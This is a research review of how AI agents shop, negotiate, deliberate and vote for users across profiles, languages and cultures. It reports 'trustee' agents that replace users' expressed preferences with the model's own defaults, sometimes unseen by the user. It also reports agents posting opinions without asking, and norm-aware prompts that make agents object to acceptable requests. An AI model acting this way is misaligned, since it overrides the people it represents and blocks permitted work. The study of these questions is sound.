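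That simulation had no famous brands to explain the result. The customers' agents appeared to decide mostly on price, and many agents that follow the same rule and see the same prices will choose the same seller. Concentration is harmless if the seller is good and customers have similar needs, but dishonesty was frequent in these markets and the customers' agents did too little to punish it. More capable agents wouldn't necessarily reduce the concentration, because they may agree even more closely on which offer looks best.

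Models also differ in how thoroughly they search. *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, describes a case in which GPT-5-mini bought the first plausible moisturiser it opened, for $19.99. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash went back, compared other options and found a suitable one for $13.45. This is a single example, but it suggests why the order of a page can matter so much for some agents, because when an agent stops at the first acceptable product, whoever ranked the list effectively decides what it buys.

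Newer models have since replaced all of these. The general patterns have held across at least one new generation of models, but the market shares shifted so much between versions that the specific figures probably don't apply to today's agents.

Commercial shopping agents have one safeguard that the experiments lack. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes current services, such as Meta's Muse, that select products but buy them only with the user's approval. The user can therefore reject a purchase she can see is wrong, but she still doesn't see the options the agent passed over.

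In a theoretical model, Guo and colleagues find that even an assistant's shortlist of a shopper's two best options can leave her worse off. Shoppers in the model give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. If the better product looks expensive next to the other one, a shopper may switch to the cheaper product and lose more in quality than she saves.

### What a profile makes an agent do

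In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, a review of research on agents as consumers, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) expect that giving agents profiles of their users could make the agents' purchases less uniform. But they also cite evidence that models follow uncommon preferences less reliably and, when given a profile, may behave like a stereotype of the person described.

Agents respond to profiles. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for headphones in conversation with a seller's agent. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a short description of its customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights. The researchers wrote six descriptions to suggest customers who would pay at most $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500, without stating these amounts. In the other half, the agent had the customer's maximum price and an instruction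 to keep it secret.

Another model read the conversations and estimated the most that each customer would pay. Its estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the intended amount when the agent had a description of the customer, but by only $0.21 when it had a secret budget. Deleting the customer's occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts only lowered the figure for descriptions to $0.93, so the agent had revealed the customer's likely spending by how it shopped, such as which features it asked about.

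Alavi and Nozari treat this mainly as a privacy problem, since a seller could use the estimate to charge more. It is also an example of an agent shopping for a type of person rather than for the individual. The $500 customer was fictional, and the researchers set the amount by judging what someone like that would pay. The experiment shows that the models' estimates matched that judgment, not that the judgment is true of actual consultants or students. A graduate student who had saved for a year to buy excellent headphones might find her agent haggling over cheap ones because it based her budget on her being a student.

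### Whether a long profile captures the person

An agent given only a few lines about someone's job has little choice but to assume the person is typical of people in that job. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, checking whether agents still do this when they have much more information. They used "digital twins", which are language models given detailed information about a real person and instructed to answer as that person would.

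The twins drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics, which took people an average of 145 minutes. Then 1,784 of the same Americans took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes in total, ranging from whether they would share an article to how they felt about hiring algorithms. Their twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

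Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The third column below converts this into points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average error on a 1–7 scale | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.51 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 | 0.145 |
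| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 1.60 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 2.23 | 0.001 |

A full profile of over 500 answers reduced the average error by less than a tenth of a point compared with no profile, and the difference between the full profile and 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. Correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that gave higher answers than other twins, improved more clearly. But a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

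Peng and colleagues use an example to show how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only demographics, the model predicts 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Given full profiles, it might predict 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. An agent that predicted wedding gifts this way would correctly identify the more generous of two guests and still get both amounts wrong.

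Subtracting the same amount from every twin's answer to correct a shared error wouldn't help much here, because it wouldn't change the correlation. The researchers also tried different models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero.

Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of the underlying model as a prior belief about how anyone would answer, which a person's profile then updates. The profiles didn't move the twins far enough from this prior. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin was closer to the model with no profile (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person it represented (0.252).

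The wedding example shows how much an agent should update on a person's own record. Suppose 80% of a guest's community prefers to give cash, and everyone follows their own preference nine times out of ten. If the agent's memory shows that she gave goods at one earlier wedding, the chance that she prefers cash falls from 80% to 31%. After two such weddings, it falls to 5%. One relevant record should therefore outweigh her community's preference, and an agent that still sends cash after the second wedding is stereotyping her despite having evidence of her own preference.

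It is less certain whether the twins did the same thing. Their answers were even closer to those of the twins that had only demographics (0.132), which Peng and colleagues take as a sign of stereotyping. But answers from the same model are likely to resemble each other anyway, and the demographic facts included political party and ideology, which help predict many opinions. The model relied heavily on group information, but the rise in correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 shows that it also used individual information from the other answers.

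The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A model whose answers lean toward the middle of the scale would be expected to match moderates better. The differences by education and income are harder to explain this way, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data overrepresent better-off people. A company that checked only the average accuracy of its agents would miss that some groups were getting less out of personalisation.

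An agent needn't copy everything about its user. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when their human counterparts got them wrong. That is a flaw in a simulation of a person, but often an advantage in an agent that acts for one. On matters of taste and opinion, a mismatch is a failure for the agent too, because the user's own answer is the standard.

### Why interview-based twins score higher

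Another team built twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews and reported much better results. Those twins had a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. The two studies used different measures, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. People who take the same survey twice change some of their answers, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match them all. If people repeated 80% of their answers and the twin matched 68%, its relative accuracy would be 85%. The adjustment is sensible, but it always gives a higher number than the raw score, and it doesn't show how well a model would have done without the interview.

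In an earlier test using the mega-study's dataset, twins built from the same 500 answers had a raw accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%. The mega-study found a similar raw accuracy of about 75% on new questions, but a model with no information about the person reached 73%, so the personal answers added only about two percentage points.

The correlations also differ because the interview study calculated them across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Suppose almost everyone rates honesty in a friend at 6 or 7 and paying higher taxes at 1 or 2. A model that predicted 6.5 and 1.5 for everyone would have a high correlation across questions because it would closely match how each person's answers rise and fall. But its correlation across people would count as zero because its predictions would be the same for everyone.

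Both correlations are legitimate measures. A high correlation across questions means that an agent is unlikely to do something almost nobody would want. Only the correlation across people shows whether the agent can distinguish its user's preferences from other people's, which is what personalisation is supposed to add.

Interviews may still be better than questionnaires, because people can explain their reasons and bring up things nobody thought to ask about. Peng and colleagues question the evidence so far because the transcripts aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, and because the model may have seen results from well-known surveys during training. A fair comparison would put interview-based twins through the same new studies and score them both ways.

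### When the profile is only a name or a memory file

Few users will answer 500 questions, and many agents start with little more than a name. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis which found that the user's name was the most common single memory ChatGPT stored. To test what models do with a name, the researchers added a line such as "My name is Jun" to questions about food, clothing and traditions, using 900 popular first names from 30 countries. They tested four small open models from the Llama, Mistral, Aya and DeepSeek families, and ran a smaller test on GPT-4o mini. Another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture, and agreed with human annotators 95% of the time.

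When models were given no name, their answers drew most often on Japanese and Indian culture, similar to the lean toward Japan in other tests of models' cultural defaults. Adding a name moved answers away from this default. For clothing, answers favoured the culture of the name's country 12.1% of the time on average, up from 7.1% without a name. The effect was strongest for names from countries such as Korea and Russia. With Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, some models' answers were less specific to those countries than their answers without a name.

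Names that several countries share are the most revealing. Answers to a user called Juan favoured Mexico 13.9% of the time, the United States 11.3%, Spain 6.2% and Peru 3.0%. Users called Mark or James got American suggestions far more often than Canadian ones. Pawar and colleagues conclude that models flatten identities by tying a name to one dominant country.

The figures support this conclusion only in part. Canada has about an eighth of the US population, so a guess based only on a name should be Canada much less often than the US, and for Mark the ratio was about one to ten. Ireland came up about three times as often as Canada, although it is far smaller. The name seems to be associated unevenly with several countries rather than with just one, and some of these associations are reasonable guesses. But a guess that is reasonable for people called Mark in general can still be wrong for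 a Canadian Mark, who may not know that his name is the reason for the suggestions he gets.

A memory file can similarly affect how an agent interprets things. *CuPS*, a 2026 benchmark, tests how agents read signals whose meaning varies between cultures. Its tasks cover gestures, how to group three items, and how time maps onto space. Agents built on Qwen and Llama models each read these signals in a characteristic way. When the researchers gave them a memory file about a user, their readings shifted depending on the user's country, even when the file only implied the country.

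*CuPS* took its profiles from a collection of synthetic personas, so it could not check the agent's reading of a gesture against a real user's. The results show that a memory file can change an agent's cultural assumptions, but not that the new assumptions fit the user better. They also suggest that a note can have unintended effects. For example, someone who records her home town so that the agent can book trains may also change how it interprets a colleague's thumbs-up.

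Other evidence suggests that such changes are incomplete. *DiSCo* gave six models explicit cultural prompts and then added facts about the cultures, but the models' original preferences persisted. This is compatible with *CuPS*, because a profile can shift an agent's choices in the right direction but not far enough, as it did with the digital twins. A user whose agent has begun to suggest Indonesian gifts could easily conclude that it now understands her customs, when its choices have moved only part of the way from its default toward those of a typical Indonesian.

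## How agents perform in other languages and under other social norms

An agent can fail a user in another country in three ways. It may do the task worse because the request is in her language, rely on poorer sources because of the country involved, or finish the task but break a local norm. The guest in Jakarta could face all three. Her agent might misread her Indonesian and cancel the wrong ticket, take Yogyakarta's customs from an outdated page for tourists, or send wine to a family that doesn't drink. Each failure needs its own remedy, and most tests measure only one of the three.

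### The same task in another language

Most agent tests are in English, so the easiest way to measure a language gap is to translate one. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 tasks from four existing tests into eleven languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Hebrew and Korean. The tests covered general web research, software repair, hard mathematics and resistance to malicious instructions. For each test, the researchers ran one established open-source agent three times per language, changing only the language of the request. The agents performed worse and were less secure in languages other than English. The drop in performance varied by task and was larger when more of the agent's input was in the other language.

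That last result suggests that MAPS may understate the problem for some users. It translated only the instructions and left web pages, code and tools in English, as in many current products. An agent whose user also keeps her email and calendar in Hindi has far more Hindi to read. Translation errors, however, could make MAPS overstate the problem. Native speakers checked 2,200 of the translations and judged 94.2% clear enough to answer confidently, so the other 5.8% may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the agent.

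The agents in MAPS ran on older models, such as o1 and GPT-4. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that translates the user's emails, calendar and other data as well as the request. The agent works on a simulated phone, and software compares its actions with the ones the task requires. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

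All seven agents did worse in the ten other languages than in English. The gap ranged from 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a Qwen 3.6 model, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1. Extra attempts didn't help most agents recover the loss, because they failed the same scenarios every time. More reasoning effort or a larger model from the same family hardly narrowed the gap. Gemini had the smallest gap but scored lower than Claude and GPT-5.4 both in English and in the other languages, so a small gap doesn't make an agent the best choice.

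Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to real failures by the agents, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to errors in the marking. If those proportions held for every agent, real failures would account for a loss of about 5 points for Gemini and 10 for the Qwen model.

However, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the agent or from a bad translation. Linguists who read the agents' records found that in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, the most serious cases of agents doing too much came from missing grammatical cues, such as articles and plurals. In English, "cancel the ticket" refers to one ticket. The Indonesian "batalkan tiketnya" can refer to one or several, so an agent might cancel them all. The agent is partly at fault, because a careful one would ask. But an Indonesian speaker with several tickets would probably have said which one she meant, whereas a request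 translated from English no longer shows that it meant only one.

Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) created the tasks in *WorldBench* separately for each place instead of translating them. The 1,600 office tasks cover seven languages and eight cultures and use local names, currencies and documents. Reviewers who knew each language and culture checked them. An agent passes only if it completes the task and leaves every unrelated file unchanged. The table gives the pass rates of the three best models in four of the eight settings.

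| Model | English (US) | Italian | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 49.1% | 46.2% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.4% | 48.1% | 47.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% | 43.5% |

Because the tasks differ between places, the low Chinese scores may partly mean that the Chinese tasks were harder. Comparing models with each other is safer, since they all did the same tasks. Gemini beat Qwen by 2.4 points in American English but trailed it by 4.9 in Chinese. That suggests Qwen, a Chinese model, has a home advantage on office tasks. The surveys of models' values did not find such an advantage.

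Neither MAPS nor WorldBench includes a language with as little text on the web as Gujarati or Amharic. Agents' performance already drops in German and Chinese, which have plenty of web text, so agents probably do even worse for speakers of languages like Gujarati and Amharic, though this is an extrapolation.

**Harmful requests.** *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models with harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring a refusal as 1 and full compliance as 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and across all four languages, but moderation filters blocked every request to these two models before it reached them. The scores show that the filters worked in all four languages. They don't show how the models would have responded, so they aren't evidence that the models have no language gap.

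Of the other twelve models, seven scored lower across the four languages than in English alone, three scored higher and two scored the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because English made up a quarter of the combined sample, the model's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. These scores came from single prompts, not agent tasks. A filter can protect an agent's user as effectively as a cautious model would, but it doesn't help when the agent misreads a harmless request.

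### Where the agent gets its information

Even an agent that understands Persian perfectly depends on what it looks up, and it may search less often in Persian than in English. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* (2026) audited how models with web search answer political questions about Iran. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web for 21% of the Persian prompts, compared with 54% of the same prompts in English, and answered the rest from its training data. The English figure comes from only 12 prompts, each run twice, but the difference is large. Users who have turned on web search would reasonably assume that the model was using it.

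When a model does search, the search engine can matter more than the model. Gazzetta scored how far each answer supported or challenged the Iranian state's account, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average scores of five models using their own search tools differed by at most 0.20. When seven models shared one search index, their averages differed by at most 0.08. About a third of each model's citations from that index were to outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda, and less than 16% were to Iranian state or licensed media. Someone who consulted two agents for independent accounts might get both from the same outlets.

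In *Three AI Agents, Two Countries, and One Very Uneven World Wide Web* (2026), Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, asked three agents to update the World Bank's public database on how governments buy goods and services. The agents were Meta's Muse, Claude Cowork with Opus 5.5, and GPT 6.1 Sol. She gave the instructions in English for the United States and in Farsi for Iran. Each agent had to find the missing or outdated entries in a country's profile, research them with priority for official sources, and put its proposed values in a spreadsheet with a source and date for each. It then had to register on the site and prepare a request for the changes.

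At the start, Claude couldn't load the live profile for either country, because the site builds its pages with JavaScript and Claude's network settings blocked the data file. It asked Pakzad whether she wanted to upload the page or have it continue without the page. She skipped the question, and Claude used another World Bank service, which had data from 2018, while the live site had a 2022 profile. An agent that starts from the older figures could waste effort on entries the World Bank has already updated, or request a correction to a value the site no longer shows. The problem occurred for both countries, so the cause was access to the site, not the language of the request.

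The agents also differed in how much they involved her. GPT asked once for permission to visit websites and offered to cover all relevant sites, while Muse never asked. Claude asked nine times for each country. Its requests for the United States were all for government sites, while those for Iran were mostly for sites with Iranian addresses, with some for Persian Wikipedia. This could mean usable official sources were harder to find for Iran, though Wikipedia is also a sensible place to look for leads.

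Pakzad approved all eighteen requests. She compares this kind of oversight to cookie pop-ups and terms of service, which people routinely accept. A user who sees a request to visit a site also has little basis for judging whether the agent will find current information there.

Because Pakzad changed the country and the language together, her test can't show which of them caused a difference. Asking about Iran in English and about the United States in Farsi would help separate the two. A single task also can't show how often agents fail, especially since Gazzetta found that when models used their own search tools, two runs of the same prompt shared only 13% to 31% of their cited sites. The test does clearly show how a failure can start. An agent couldn't open a page and replaced it with older data before it had done any research.

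### Breaking a norm while completing the task

Wine is a respectful gift in China but unsuitable in Iran, which prohibits alcohol. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) introduces CASA, a benchmark built from cases like this. It has 1,225 requests, all in English, about shopping or online discussions in 17 countries. About half of the requests break a local norm. In one, the user wants to buy a clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby, but giving a clock there suggests the recipient's death. People from each country confirmed the norms, and the researchers removed those that drew wide disagreement within a country.

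CASA has four measures, with GPT-4o as the judge:

- **Awareness** is the share of norm-breaking requests for which the agent points out the problem.
- **Education** is the share of those responses that also guide the user toward something suitable.
- **Helpfulness** is the share of acceptable requests that the agent handles well without breaking a norm.
- **Violation** is the share of cases in which the agent uses unsuitable products or comments from a misleading web page.

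The researchers gave each model the same norm-breaking requests in two settings, as an ordinary chatbot and as a web agent. The table shows awareness for two of the models.

| How the model ran | GPT-4o, shopping | GPT-4, shopping | GPT-4o, forums | GPT-4, forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a chatbot | 18% | 22% | 57% | 47% |
| As a web agent | 8% | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| As an agent told it is culturally aware | 9% | 7% | 16% | 12% |
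| As an agent with a new stopping rule and examples | 26% | 32% | 51% | 53% |

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the agents' low scores, because the same models recognised many more of the problems when run as chatbots. Qiu and colleagues suspect that an agent reduces a request to search keywords, so a request that mentions a gift, China and a clock becomes a search for clocks. The agent's instructions probably contributed too. They required it to stop if a task was impossible but didn't define "impossible", and both of their worked examples were culturally neutral.

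The most effective change was to tell the agent that it could stop, and explain why, if a request violated a cultural or social norm, and to replace the neutral examples with two that involved such norms. This raised the agent's awareness far more than describing it as culturally aware. But GPT-4's helpfulness on acceptable shopping requests fell from 91% to 72%, and GPT-4o's from 90% to 86%, perhaps because an agent that looks harder for offence also objects to gifts that are fine.

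The new instructions were less reliable when the problem was on the web page. In this test, the user asks for a gift without naming one, and the shop stocks only unsuitable items, such as four loud clocks. GPT-4o chose one 46% of the time under the original instructions and 32% under the new ones. GPT-4's rate rose from 35% to 40%, and its rate on the discussion forums rose from 43% to 52%. These figures measure how often an agent accepts a bad selection instead of stopping or looking elsewhere, not how often it would buy a clock from an ordinary shop that also sells suitable gifts such as baby blankets.

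Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 questions and answers about cultural practices. Without changes to the agent's instructions, awareness fell from 12% to 10% in shopping and rose from 9% to 15% on forums. They conclude that fine-tuning and prompting complement each other, but whether they do depends on the prompt. When the prompt included two norm-related examples but no new stopping rule, fine-tuning raised awareness from 21% to 29% in shopping and from 42% to 55% on forums. When the prompt also included the new rule, fine-tuning raised awareness from 60% to 65% on forums but lowered it from 45% to 41% in shopping.

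Fine-tuning appeared to work better on misleading shopping pages, where it cut the violation rate from 25% to 7%. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the fine-tuned agents often stopped too early or searched for a phrase from the request without checking whether the results met the user's need. The violation rate may have fallen partly because the agents bought less.

CASA's percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o succeeded less than 10% of the time on ordinary shopping and forum tasks and current agents are much more capable. But a more capable agent is also more likely to complete the order for the wine, unless it recognises that the gift is unsuitable. The benchmark also assumes that users should revise any request that breaks a norm, which leaves out users who know the norm and reject it.

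### How language changes a negotiation

Language can also affect the deals that agents make. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, play 4,320 negotiation games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The rules and incentives were the same in every language.

The clearest effects came from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Agents accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati, so they rejected proposals more than twice as often in Gujarati as in English. The acceptance rate in Hindi, 88.3%, was not significantly different from the English rate. First offers averaged 38 units out of about 100 in Punjabi, compared with 43 in English and 45 in Hindi. Negotiations took longer in all three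 Indian languages than in English, but neither player's average payoff differed significantly.

In a second game, a buyer and a seller negotiated a price. Punjabi negotiations took slightly longer than English ones, but the language made no significant difference to who got the better deal. Average seller gains differed by only about one unit between languages. The choice of model mattered far more, at least in this game. In English, GPT-4o sold for 19 to 20 units above its minimum price, while GPT-3.5 sold for less than one unit above its minimum.

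In the third game, the agents traded about 16 units of resources in English and nearly 19 in each of the other languages. Sinha and colleagues describe the extra trading as richer exploration, but the two players' average payoffs added up to 60 in every language, and neither player did significantly better or worse in the other languages than in English.

The comparison with English is imperfect because agents in the other three languages received an extra instruction to bargain only in that language and "Negotiate accordingly". Some of the differences from English may therefore come from the instruction, which could even have encouraged a model to imitate a stereotype of Punjabi negotiators. A difference in instructions can't explain why Punjabi offers were lower than Hindi ones, since both groups received the same wording. When the researchers reworded the instruction or wrote it in the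 local script, acceptance remained lower in Gujarati and Punjabi, and Punjabi still produced the lowest first offers.

Sinha and colleagues warn against treating these results as evidence of how Punjabi or Gujarati speakers negotiate. No people took part in the study, and the researchers attribute the differences to patterns in the models' training data. A developer who mistook the low offers in Punjabi for a cultural preference and built them into an agent would be stereotyping Punjabi-speaking users, who might lose deals as a result.

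## Agents that deliberate or vote for people

When an agent negotiates a price, what its user wants is usually fairly clear. An agent that votes or deliberates for her may have to take a position on something she has never considered, such as whether her city should add fluoride to its water. That position then depends more on the model's defaults, and the outcome binds other people as well as her. Political theorists have long disagreed about how much a human representative should decide for voters, and the same question arises for agents.

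### Delegates and trustees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes two roles for representatives. Delegates follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, while trustees follow their own understanding of the best action. Edmund Burke argued for the trustee role in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol (reprinted by the University of Chicago Press). He accepted that their wishes should carry great weight and that their interest should come before his own, but he would not sacrifice to them "his unbiassed opinion, his mature judgment, his enlightened conscience". The encyclopedia counts James Madison as a leading defender of the delegate role. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to language models and quotes Madison's warning that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

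The roles conflict when the voter's opinion and the representative's judgment differ. A delegate then needs to know only what the voter thinks, while a trustee also has to judge what the policy would do and which outcomes would be good for the voter. An AI trustee gets most of that judgment from its model. Burke was one member of a large assembly, but if ten million people use trustees built on one model, ten million votes depend on the same set of judgments. Delegates also rely on the model's defaults, because they have to guess whatever the user hasn't told them. Even digital twins built from long questionnaires stayed close to the model's own answers.

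### Voting for what is good for someone

To measure the difference, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with varied demographics. Four models then voted yes or no for each person on two sets of policies. One set covered contested questions such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. The other covered five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, vaccination, water fluoridation, genetically modified food and free trade. Each policy also had a reworded version in which a yes vote meant the opposite.

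As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well each vote would serve the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The total for each option was

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and the trustee voted for the option with the higher total. Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose yes scores 40 in the first period and gains 10 in each later one, while no always scores 60. At α = 1, yes wins by 390 to 360. At α = 0.5, no wins by 118 to 97. Another version of the trustee used just one short-term and one long-term score. In both versions, every score is the model's own forecast. A biography says little about how a pension policy will affect someone in 25 years, so the model's opinions have plenty of room to enter.

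Fulay and colleagues also asked each model how it would vote with no voter to represent. On the contested policies, these default votes tended to be liberal. Trustees that gave heavy weight to the long term matched the model's default more often than delegates did. The share of matching votes rose from 57% with delegates to 72% with these trustees for Claude Sonnet, from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% of profiles with delegates to 92% with trustees. There were exceptions, such as the minimum wage, on which Claude Sonnet's trustees matched its default less often than its delegates did.

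The shift was very uneven across voters.

| Voter profiles | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
| Democrat | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Under the trustees, the gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 points to 24. Across all the profiles, the trustees amplified the majority view, because the default was already the more common vote and became even more common. Among the Republican profiles alone, the default went from a minority position to the majority one. Republican and low-income voters moved most, and they had the most room to move because their delegate votes matched the default least often. The two income groups ended up only two points apart under the trustees.

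On the topics where experts agree, the same shift looks like an improvement. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% among Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% among low-income ones. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose trustees were on average slightly further from the experts, mainly because their votes on tariffs and modified food depended on how the question was worded.

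However, every model's default already matched the experts on all five topics, so the experiment can't show whether trustees move toward expert opinion or toward the model's default. A fairer test would use questions on which the two differ.

There is another argument for trustees besides this result. Fulay and colleagues connect the choice between trustee and delegate to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A pure delegate would cast a vote based on a user's false belief without comment, while a trustee might spare her a poor decision. But a trustee might also override her values, and she may never find out, because the vote is cast in her name either way. Fulay and colleagues want any move toward trusteeship to be explicit to users, and they warn that a general shift would give model providers a great deal of power. As a compromise, the agent could use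 its own judgment about a policy's likely effects and the user's judgment about which outcomes matter, though the two are hard to separate in practice.

The voters were fictional, so nobody knows whether real people with these biographies would have voted as the delegates predicted, or whether they would have approved of the trustees' votes. The models are also old. The two larger ones showed bigger gaps between the delegate and trustee roles than their smaller versions did, which is a reason to repeat the experiment on current models.

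An agent that represents a minority voter imperfectly can still serve her better than no vote at all, provided that it has learned from her own votes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which artificial delegates learn how people vote on local budgets and vote for them when they are absent. In the model, influence was more equal with the delegates, and minorities got what they wanted more regularly.

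### Opinions an agent writes without asking

How well an agent can represent its user is limited by what the user tells it, and in a group, the effort each person puts into explaining depends on everyone else's. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) extends the model by Castro and colleagues, in which users weigh the effort of explaining their preferences against the benefit of a better fit. The extension covers two people who send agents to make a joint decision. In both models, the more a user explains, the closer her agent's position is to her preference and the further it is from the default. The joint decision is the average of the two agents' positions.

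Suppose Alice's preference is a distance d from the model's default. If Bob says nothing, the benefit to her of starting to explain her preference is proportional to d². If Bob wants the exact opposite and has explained himself fully, the benefit is 1.5 times as large, because he has moved the decision away from what she wants. If he wants the same thing and has explained himself fully, it is half as large, because he has already moved the decision toward what she wants. People who disagree therefore reveal more than people who agree. Two people who share an unusual preference may each leave some of the explaining to the other, and the decision then stays closer to the model's default than either of them wants.

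*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents deliberate for real users. The site had gathered 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions at the time of writing. An agent interviews its user and keeps a memory file about her. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion for her without asking. If she sends it to a particular deliberation, it interviews her on the topic first.

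Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had a substantial memory file. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably doesn't come from one company's model.

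Agents with longer memory files about their users didn't give more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more like the others in the same deliberation, with a rank correlation of 0.15. Low and colleagues caution that users with long profiles may be a less varied group. Another possibility is that even a long file doesn't cover the question being discussed. An agent given a page about someone's job and hobbies has to guess her views on AI regulation, but could learn them from a short interview on the topic.

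The comparison with interviews is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 33 interview opinions against 766 unprompted ones, and the users who sat through an interview may have had stronger or more unusual views. More importantly, if the users of a site about AI governance mostly agree, accurate opinions should be alike, and an agent that invented an eccentric view for each user would score as more diverse despite being less accurate. Low and colleagues acknowledge that diversity is an imperfect proxy and cite a stricter standard, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the decision it would have reached with that person taking part. Testing that would require the same people to deliberate both in person and through their agents.

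### One statement for the whole group

Each deliberation on the site produces one consensus statement. Any agent can propose a statement, and every agent ranks all the proposals. A voting rule called the Schulze method then picks the winner by comparing the proposals in pairs. Low and colleagues compared the Schulze method with nine other methods on ten deliberations. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, assessed from each agent's point of view whether a statement represented that agent's user better than a baseline written by a single model. They also rated how actionable each statement was from 1 to 5. The table shows three of the methods.

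| How the statement was chosen | Beat the baseline (OpenAI judge) | Beat the baseline (Anthropic judge) | Actionable (OpenAI judge) | Actionable (Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes it, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model proposes distinctive minority positions, agents rank | 14% | 23% | 1.9 | 1.3 |

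Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, because a statement that names who must do what by when will lose some supporters. The top two rows support this, but the size of the trade-off depends a lot on the judge. The OpenAI judge gave the specific statement a low score for representing users, while the Anthropic judge rated it almost as highly as the site's own method. No users scored the statements, so we don't know which judge was closer to their opinion.

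The bottom row shows that a statement built around a distinctive position lost most of its comparisons, which is a problem for minorities but is expected when a group has to share a single text. Even an agent that represents its user perfectly can't prevent this, but a different format can. The deliberation platform Pol.is, for example, shows clusters of opinion instead of choosing one.

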